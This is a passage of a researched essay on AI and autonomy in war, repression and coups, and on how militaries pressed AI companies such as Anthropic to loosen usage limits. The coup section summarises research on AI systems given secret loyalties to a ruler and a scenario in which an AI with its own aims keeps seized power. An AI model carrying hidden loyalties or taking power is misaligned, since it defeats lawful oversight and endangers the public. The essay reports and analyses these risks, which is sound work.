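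The last line of defence has even less time. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, is effective only to about 1.5 kilometres, which the same missile covers in five seconds. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at incoming objects by itself. When two Iraqi missiles hit the *Stark* in 1987, its Phalanx was on standby. Automatic mode can also endanger friendly forces. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff (metal strips) that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse a missile, and several rounds hit the battleship. On land, the largely automated Patriot system contributed to the deaths of three allied aircrew in 2003.

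Crews can limit these risks by switching to automatic mode only when they expect an attack, and there are few civilians on the open sea. Neither helps much when defending a large city that is attacked nearly every night. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) write in *A war of drones* that Russia tried in 2026 to impose an all-out air war on Ukraine with drones. Ukraine's cheapest defence is the interceptor drone, which chases and destroys an attacker. But Rushton (2026) reports in *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* that the Geran-5 is too fast for many interceptors. Defenders have only a third as long to respond to a drone that flies three times as fast.

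By late September Ukraine was still destroying 55 percent of the jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*), and Zelenskyy said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on such drones and on loitering munitions in 2027. *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the interception rate then improved, but that disruptions to the satellite internet service Starlink threatened the progress. Defenders who depend on a communications link also have a reason to automate. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step. Interceptors aim at other drones, so their mistakes would usually be less deadly than those of attack drones, but an interceptor could still hit a helicopter.

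### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, more than for any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

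The Pentagon aims to have its Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It intends to nominate a commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but under the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

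The command's stated mission does not require weapons to choose their own targets, despite its name. The memo refers to cheap "unmanned capabilities", which include drones flown by remote pilots, and to "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack cost. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes a similar shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper AI-driven ones. Separate US policy governs what such weapons may do without an operator.

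Large numbers of cheap drones would still create pressure to automate. Flying 10,000 drones with one pilot each takes 10,000 pilots and many radio channels. If one person supervises 20 drones, 500 people are enough, but each drone gets an average of only three seconds of attention per minute.

### The flash-war argument

Some analysts fear that opposing automated systems could turn a small clash into a serious one before people understood what was happening. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, popularised this idea of a *flash war* in *Army of None* (2018). The danger is greatest in a crisis between armed rivals who are not yet fighting. One side's drone might fly too close to a ship, the ship's defences might shoot it down, and the first side's software might treat that as an attack and fire back.

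Such an exchange grows or dies out depending on how strongly each side replies. If every reply is one and a half times as large as the attack before it, a single shot leads to a tenth reply of about 58 shots. If every reply is only 0.8 times as large, the exchange ends after about five shots in all. Speed determines how much time people have to step in, though it does not change these totals. The tenth reply comes after 100 seconds if replies are ten seconds apart, but after ten hours if they are an hour apart, which gives leaders time to telephone each other.

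Scharre compares the danger with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. According to US regulators, a fund company was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion through a program that set its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, with much of the drop coming within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. Economists still dispute how much the fund company's sale contributed to the crash, but nobody had intended the programs to interact like this.

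Rival armies would have similar difficulty predicting how their systems would interact, because each keeps its software secret and they cannot test it together. The market recovered after an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. War has no close equivalent, because no authority can halt both armies at once and deaths cannot be reversed.

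The comparison with the stock market also exaggerates how fast a war could spread. Trading programs can exchange contracts in thousandths of a second, whereas a drone may need minutes to reach its target and a ship soon runs out of missiles. A Phalanx that fires by mistake can destroy an aircraft, but it cannot attack the airfield the aircraft came from. A flash war could spread widely only if governments let software order attacks on the enemy's bases or territory. Automated cyber operations are closer in speed to stock trading, and they do not run out of ammunition.

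No flash war is known to have happened. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) provides the most relevant evidence, a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but this was a single game with invented weapons. In a real incident in June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, but President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone had remote operators, so the incident does not test autonomy, but it suggests that losing machines instead of people can make restraint easier, provided someone has time to decide.

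### The case for autonomy, and soldiers' reasons for keeping control

Autonomous weapons could also reduce harm. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, and it cannot take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites the Army survey in which some soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break its rules.

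Better aim could also help. At a hit rate of 15 percent, almost six drones miss for each one that hits, and those that miss may explode somewhere else. At 75 percent, one drone misses for every three that hit. The downing of Iran Air 655 also offers some support, since the *Vincennes* might not have fired if its captain had relied only on the computer's data.

Arkin's argument depends on software that can recognise a civilian or a surrendering soldier, and nothing published about the drones in Ukraine shows that they can do this. Hit rates do not measure this ability, because an accurate strike on the wrong van may still count as a hit. Accuracy also makes attacks cheaper, so a commander may order more of them. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest in defence against missiles and drones, where the targets are machines and a slow response can kill people.

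Soldiers also have practical reasons to keep control of drones, apart from law and ethics. A drone that attacks anything in an area may attack their own side, especially in Ukraine, where both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. A pilot can recognise a wooden decoy, spare a truck that friendly troops have just captured, or switch to a better target that appears on the way. The pilot's video also shows where the enemy is and whether the strike worked. Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can prove with video, and exchange the points for new drones.

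InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, gave similar reasons in June 2026 why Kokhanovskyy's test remained a single experiment. Fully autonomous attacks need careful planning and put friendly troops and civilians at risk, and it was unclear whether the drones chose targets as well as pilots do. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous drones and made the key decisions themselves. Pilots can keep making those decisions as long as enough drones reach their targets with the help of a cable, a relay or a lock-on made before the signal fails.

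## AI in civil wars, repression and coups

A drone pilot in Ukraine can often recognise the enemy by a vehicle, a trench or a uniform. In many civil wars the fighters dress like their neighbours and go home at night, so the government has to identify them before it can attack or arrest them. The government also depends on soldiers and police who may have friends and relatives on the other side, and who sometimes refuse to act.

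### Finding 5,000 fighters among a million adults

Suppose a province has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 5,000 are fighters. The army trains a classifier, software that sorts people into groups, on phone records and similar data. It flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Its list contains 4,750 fighters (0.95 × 5,000) and 9,950 other people (0.01 × 995,000). Despite these low error rates, only about 32 percent of the 14,700 people on the list are fighters.

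The list is so inaccurate because fighters are rare, just as most missile alarms on a quiet day are false because attacks are rare. On a battlefield where 5,000 of 10,000 people are enemy soldiers, the same classifier would flag 4,750 soldiers and 50 other people, so 99 percent of the people on its list would be soldiers.

Like Lavender, such a classifier usually scores each person, so officers can get more names by lowering the cut-off. These invented figures show what might happen in the province:

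| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Names on the list | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 3,995 | 75% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 14,700 | 32% |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 54,650 | 9% |

Lowering the cut-off from medium to low adds 150 fighters and 39,800 other people to the list, or about 265 for each extra fighter. A commander under attack may still want to lower it, because superiors will notice if a fighter who was not on the list plants a bomb. They may never learn that a man killed because he was on it was a shopkeeper. Lavender's users described similar pressure for more names.

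As with missile warnings, a second, independent source of evidence would help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would leave 4,512 fighters and about 100 other people on the medium list, so 98 percent of those listed would be fighters. But the two sources may not be independent, since a fighter's sister, landlord and doctor may look suspicious in both phone records and location data. If the second source repeated half of the first one's false alarms, slightly under half of the people left on the list would be fighters.

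Killing the wrong people may also strengthen the rebels, although the evidence is mixed. During the Vietnam War, American advisers graded the security of thousands of villages, and a computer compiled the grades every month. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) used these records and found that bombing tended to shift control of villages to the communists. But *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) found that rebel attacks fell after Russian artillery shelled Chechen villages more or less at random.

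### Surveillance and repression

Better information can make repression more selective without making it milder. In *Repression Technology* (2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared killings by the Syrian government in areas with different levels of internet access. Where access was better, a larger share of the killings targeted particular individuals rather than being indiscriminate. Gohdes attributes this to the government using online traffic to find its opponents. But the government also decided where to cut the internet, and may have cut it in places it already planned to bombard.

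Some of the best evidence on AI itself comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software after unrest. To test whether the software reduced protest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually led to protests had less effect in places that had already bought more of the software. This is more convincing than comparing calm towns with restless ones, but the places that bought more software may also have strengthened their police in other ways, and protesters are easier to deter than armed rebels.

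Police in Xinjiang, where China's government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity. According to a bulletin leaked to journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training. Few of these people are likely to have been fighters. But a more accurate classifier would not necessarily have protected anyone, because a government that wants to frighten a whole population has little reason to reduce false alarms.

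Cheaper tools have also helped in crackdowns. Myanmar's military used drones extensively to watch unarmed protesters when it began killing them after its 2021 coup, according to *The war from the sky* (2025) by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence. Such uses also cause worry outside dictatorships. Anthropic, for example, objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

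### When soldiers refuse

A ruler who has identified opponents still needs people to act against them. In February 1986, after a disputed election, the Philippine defence minister and a senior general rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos from two military camps. Hundreds of thousands of Filipinos filled a Manila avenue to protect the camps. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of the crowd and did not fire. Helicopter crews with orders to attack one of the camps landed there and joined the rebels. A marine colonel received orders to shell the same camp but stalled, saying he was still positioning his guns. Marcos fled the country on 25 February.

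Refusal also helped to stop a sitting president's attempt to seize power. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the lawmakers dragged out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not remove them, and within hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

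An officer's refusal to obey often fails to stop an operation. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, declined to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced and imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops who killed at least several hundred people. Refusal seems to matter most when many soldiers expect others to refuse too. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups that drew heavily on interviews in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that officers mainly try to join the winning side, because they don't want to fight other soldiers.

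### The case that AI could remove this check

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could allow a small group to seize power with fewer willing helpers. Even dictators have needed soldiers to use force and officials to run the state. If AI systems could do enough of this work, a leader could replace the people who might refuse. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also explained the argument in a long interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

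"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could have military and government AI built to obey him personally rather than the law. Someone at an AI company, or a foreign government, could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might then build into the systems it helped to design. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The argument is mostly about future systems, and no coup of this kind has happened.

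AI could help a leader carry out a coup or crackdown with fewer soldiers. Without very capable robots, people would still have to search houses, guard prisoners and stand outside the ministries, but the leader would not need as many of them. Suppose only 2,000 of 10,000 soldiers would fire on a crowd. A crackdown that needs 5,000 will fail. If drones and software reduced the number needed to 500, the leader could choose all of them from the loyal 2,000. In Singh's account of coups, a small force can win if the rest of the army expects it to and stays in barracks.

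Machines also need people to build, repair and supply them, and these people could refuse too, but a ruler could select and watch them more easily because there would be fewer of them. Many would also work far away, like someone who services drones in a hangar, so they would not have to see the people being attacked and might not know what their work was for.

Another objection is that soldiers are not a very good safeguard. They carry out most coups themselves, as they did in Myanmar in 2021. A general would find a coup harder if the army's weapons followed the constitution and refused unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues accept that AI could protect against coups in this way, and they want developers to build in such refusals. Much of this protection would depend on who can change the AI's instructions and whether anyone else would find out. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy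 of the essay argued that plotters would be in danger too, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power while having few people left to control it, so a system with its own aims could easily keep that power.

### Drones and the shortage of soldiers in Myanmar

The war in Myanmar gives some idea of how far existing machines can make up for a shortage of soldiers. ACLED dates the military's first reported drone strike to 2020, but the rebels were the first to rely on drones. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes how young people who had fled the crackdown in the cities and had very few rifles turned Chinese crop-spraying drones into bombers. They learned from online videos and printed some of the parts. ACLED dates the rebels' first reported drone attack to December 2021 and had recorded more than 2,100 by July 2025, counting several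 strikes on one place in a day as one. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used swarms of drones in an offensive that took large parts of northern Shan State.

The military was losing territory and soldiers, many of whom deserted in combat, and a 2024 conscription law did not bring in enough replacements. ACLED attributes the military's heavier use of drones from 2024 partly to this shortage and to a lack of foreign currency for jet fuel. The military copied some of the rebels' designs, got training from China and Russia, and jammed the rebels' radio links. China also closed some border crossings, and the price of a crop-spraying drone roughly doubled, to about $6,250. By late 2024 the military was rapidly catching up. Cheap drones had helped the rebels for about three years, but a state can usually buy more of them and put pressure on suppliers.

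Myanmar's army has kept using drones to spare its infantry. In November 2026 it sent first-person-view drones against rebels near the Thai border after heavy infantry losses and Thai warnings about stray artillery shells, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026).

But Myanmar's military still relies mostly on crewed aircraft, so a general who lost his pilots' loyalty would still be in serious trouble. Sterman (2026), in *Under the New Logic of Drone Warfare*, cites figures from the rebels' National Unity Government, which has counted 1,459 drone strikes since 2025, more than 1,600 attacks from paramotors and other crewed light aircraft, and over 7,500 air strikes. Drones account for roughly 15 percent of the total. They also kill fewer people per attack. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to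 Rise Across Myanmar* counted 40 drone strikes by the military in the first eight weeks of 2026, of which 26 targeted civilians and killed 11. ACLED's *State repression increases under Myanmar military's new leadership* attributes 153 deaths to just six air strikes on rebel detention centres that year.

### Sudan's drone war

In Sudan, both the army and its main opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have drones. The UN Human Rights Office confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths in the war between January and October 2026. Drones caused over 1,630 of them, or 73 percent according to *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan* (Bernacchi, 2026). Drone strikes in the first half of the year included 39 on markets, 20 on civilian vehicles and 16 on health facilities, according to a UN press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In about two weeks from 20 October,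 29 strikes attributed to the RSF hit power and fuel sites in 11 states, and the blackouts interrupted dialysis and surgery far from the front.

The 73 percent covers only deaths that the UN could confirm, and a massacre in a besieged town may leave far fewer witnesses than a strike on a market. In El Fasher in 2025, the RSF killed far more people, mostly with guns and at close range, than died in all the confirmed drone strikes of 2026. The UN's figures are also not evidence that software chose the targets. Drones have extended the war's reach, since a force can now attack a city that its troops could not get near.

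Drones also make it easier to deny responsibility for an attack. Before both sides in Sudan had drones, an attack from the air was fairly clearly the work of the army, which had the air force. On 29 November 2026 two strikes in West Kordofan killed 14 civilians, according to Xinhua's *14 civilians killed in 2 drone attacks in W. Sudan* (2026). A local rights group, citing witnesses, said an army drone had hit a vehicle carrying eight of them. A military source denied that the armed forces had bombed any civilian vehicle.

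Investigators can sometimes still determine who carried out a strike. Amnesty International examined nine strikes in and around the city of El Obeid that killed 37 civilians between June and August, and attributed them to the RSF. It identified no military objectives near the sites, according to its statement on allAfrica. In October, though, the UN attributed strikes on homes, markets and hospitals to both sides, according to allAfrica, which also reported that drones killed at least 306 people in three weeks that month. UN investigators have found that foreign companies help both sides obtain drones.

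### What the UN wrote about the Kargu-2 in Libya

People often cite Libya as the place where an autonomous weapon first killed someone. The claim comes from a few sentences in a 548-page report by a panel of experts for the UN Security Council (2021). In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander who had tried to take Tripoli. The government's weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the ICRC's casebook, reproduces the passage from the UN report.

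The panel wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of these autonomous systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapons attacked which people. "Remotely engaged" also sounds more like an operator at a distance than a machine acting alone.

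In the next sentence, the panel stated that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes their programming, but the panel did not report any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 without a data link chose a target itself.

The panel's words "These suffered significant casualties" most naturally refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, because they follow a sentence about the destruction of those systems. An article in The Verge took them to mean Haftar's troops. The panel did not state in the passage that a Kargu-2 had killed a person, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say this for certain. Other summaries were less precise. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the UN research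 institute UNIDIR, presents the report as saying that Kargu-2s struck a retreating column, which leaves out the "or".

Turkish sources deny that the drones chose targets. Unnamed military sources told Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) that the Kargu-2s flew to the target area by themselves and that operators then decided whether to strike. İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, acknowledged that an autonomous attack was technically possible but denied that one had happened (TURDEF's *Demir Denies UN Report*). The manufacturer, STM, denied even that the drone could strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had earlier advertised onboard machine-learning software that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. All of these sources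 had reasons to play the matter down, but their account is compatible with most of what the panel wrote.

The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks the panel "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, is more doubtful because missiles and howitzers were also firing, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. Kallenborn also notes that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or software is choosing the target. Without the drone's records or its operators' testimony, nobody can establish that it killed anyone autonomously. The evidence supports only the claim that forces in Libya used a weapon that may have been able to do so.

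The weapon was in Libya despite an arms embargo in force since 2011. In its latest report, the UN panel found that governments had continuously breached the embargo up to February 2026, and named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey (Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026)).

### The rules inside a state

The Lieber Institute thinks the fighting in Libya was probably a *non-international armed conflict*, the legal term for a civil war. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 1995 that such a conflict requires prolonged armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups.

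Once a conflict passes this threshold, *Common Article 3* applies. It has the same wording in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and binds rebels as well as governments. Each side must treat humanely everyone who is not taking an active part in the fighting, including people who have surrendered or can no longer fight because of wounds, sickness or detention. The article bans murder, torture, hostage-taking, and executions without a fair trial by a proper court. It also requires the parties to care for the wounded. It contains almost nothing on how to choose targets, so lawyers rely mainly on the customary rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution for that.

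In a civil war, an army may lawfully attack members of an armed group who have a fighting role. The ICRC's 2009 guidance excludes people who only give the group money, food or political support. A classifier that works from contacts will tend to flag many such supporters, so even some of the people it correctly links to the group may not be lawful targets. An officer who knew that 68 percent of the people on a list were not fighters could not lawfully order a strike on someone just because their name was on it.

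Below the threshold of armed conflict, human rights law allows the state to kill only as a last resort, so police have to try to arrest even a person they are sure is a rebel. The main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), forbids the arbitrary taking of life, and governments may not suspend this rule in an emergency. The rule also applies in war, when the law of armed conflict largely determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. Sudan and Libya have joined the treaty, but Myanmar has not.

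The Covenant also protects privacy, but governments can suspend this protection in an emergency, though only as far as the situation strictly requires. Surveillance is therefore easier to justify in a civil conflict than killing, even though surveillance may lead to killing. A government has a reason to call protesters terrorists and a crackdown a war, because the rules on killing are looser in war. Whether the rules of war apply depends on the facts, whatever the government calls the situation.

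Customary law requires soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders. This duty supports refusals like the one that stopped Marcos's marines, but it applies only to people. If a commander sends autonomous weapons against a crowd, the last person who can refuse on legal grounds is whoever prepares or activates them.

### Forecasting violence and recording it

The same kinds of software can protect civilians. The ViEWS project, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths from armed conflict each month, up to three years ahead. Wars already under way are fairly easy to forecast because last month's deaths are a good guide to next month's. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Mueller and Rauh focused on countries that had been at peace, where past violence is no help. They found that changes in the subjects of news reports gave some useful warning, though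 the forecasts were much less accurate than those for countries with recent fighting.

A forecast can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If only 32 percent of the places on a list were heading for war, sending mediators and food to all of them would waste some money but might save many lives. Using an equally accurate list to choose people to kill would be a catastrophe. However, governments often fail to act on warnings. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab used satellite images to track the siege of El Fasher and warned publicly of mass killing well before the RSF took the city in October 2025.

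Software has also helped people count the dead. In 2014 the Human Rights Data Analysis Group combined lists of killings in Syria for the UN. Many victims appeared on several lists under different spellings, so the group had a person judge whether sample pairs of records described the same death, and trained a model on those judgements. This reduced more than 300,000 records to 191,369 separate deaths. The group warned that the total was not a full count, because it could not include deaths that nobody had recorded.

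## How war presses governments and AI companies to loosen limits

The same kind of software can be used to count the dead or to select people to kill, and how it is used depends partly on what its makers allow and its buyers demand. War gives makers and buyers reasons to loosen the limits on its use, and so does a rival who seems to be catching up.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

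A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI, and everyone scores 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

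*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More rivals or more enmity makes the teams less careful. A larger µ makes them more careful, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formula gives complete safety and no disasters. If each team learns its own capability, however, a team that knows it is weak will take more risk. A team with a capability of 1 cuts its safety to 0.5, and the overall risk of disaster rises to 33 percent.

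If both teams also know each other's capability, the risk is 42 percent. The leader then has to cut its safety until the other team could not overtake it even by dropping all precautions. A leader with a capability 0.3 above its rival's therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while one that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. The same formulas give the risk in other cases, all with a µ of 2:

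| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's position raises the danger because teams can see when a race is close, and a government that learns its rival is just behind has a reason to hurry. This is consistent with Schelling's advice to help an enemy improve its warning system, because a government with a better system can see that no attack is coming and is calmer as a result.

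War probably raises enmity more than anything else does. Leaders who believe they face a supreme emergency would put *e* at 1 or higher, and the model does not cover values above 1.

The model only partly fits military AI. It assumes that the winner takes everything, but an army that gets a good targeting system second still has one. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A Patriot battery that can recognise friendly aircraft is both safer and a better weapon, so an army has its own reasons to pay for that kind of safety. But the model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. When a targeting system fails, most of the victims may be civilians in another country, which gives its builders less reason to be careful than the model assumes.

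### From Project Maven to "any lawful use"

Google worked on image recognition for Project Maven until its staff objected. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Other contractors continued the work.

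In February 2025, Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing globally for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons.

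Other companies also loosened their limits on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still forbade using its models to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, whose terms otherwise forbade military use. This came days after news that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version of Llama.

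Anthropic also loosened its terms for military users. Its policy for them came to permit offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, with fewer restrictions than its commercial policy, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling in the company's later dispute with the Pentagon.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". A company that wants a new contract has to accept the clause or negotiate around it, so its published policy is a poor guide to what the US military may do with its models. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for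 the use of force. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions over Maven. But in 2018 the pressure came from Google's employees, and the government let the company leave the project. In 2026 the government itself applied the pressure, and it threatened to do much more than find another supplier.

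### Two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for limiting autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. He considered today's AI too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, though he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence and did not object to partly autonomous ones like those in Ukraine. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government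 can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the court's account, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the military exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

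Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with the company, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war against Iran began a day later, and the Pentagon was reportedly still using Claude inside Maven. It had threatened a supplier whose software it was about to use in a war, though the court does not connect the deadline with the coming attack in its account.

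The Pentagon made its formal case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

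### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert military systems. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

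Lin also rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once the military has installed a version of the model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Anthropic could not access a version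 once it was installed, but it shaped each new version in training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the word "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covered only deliberate subversion, which did not include a company openly enforcing limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

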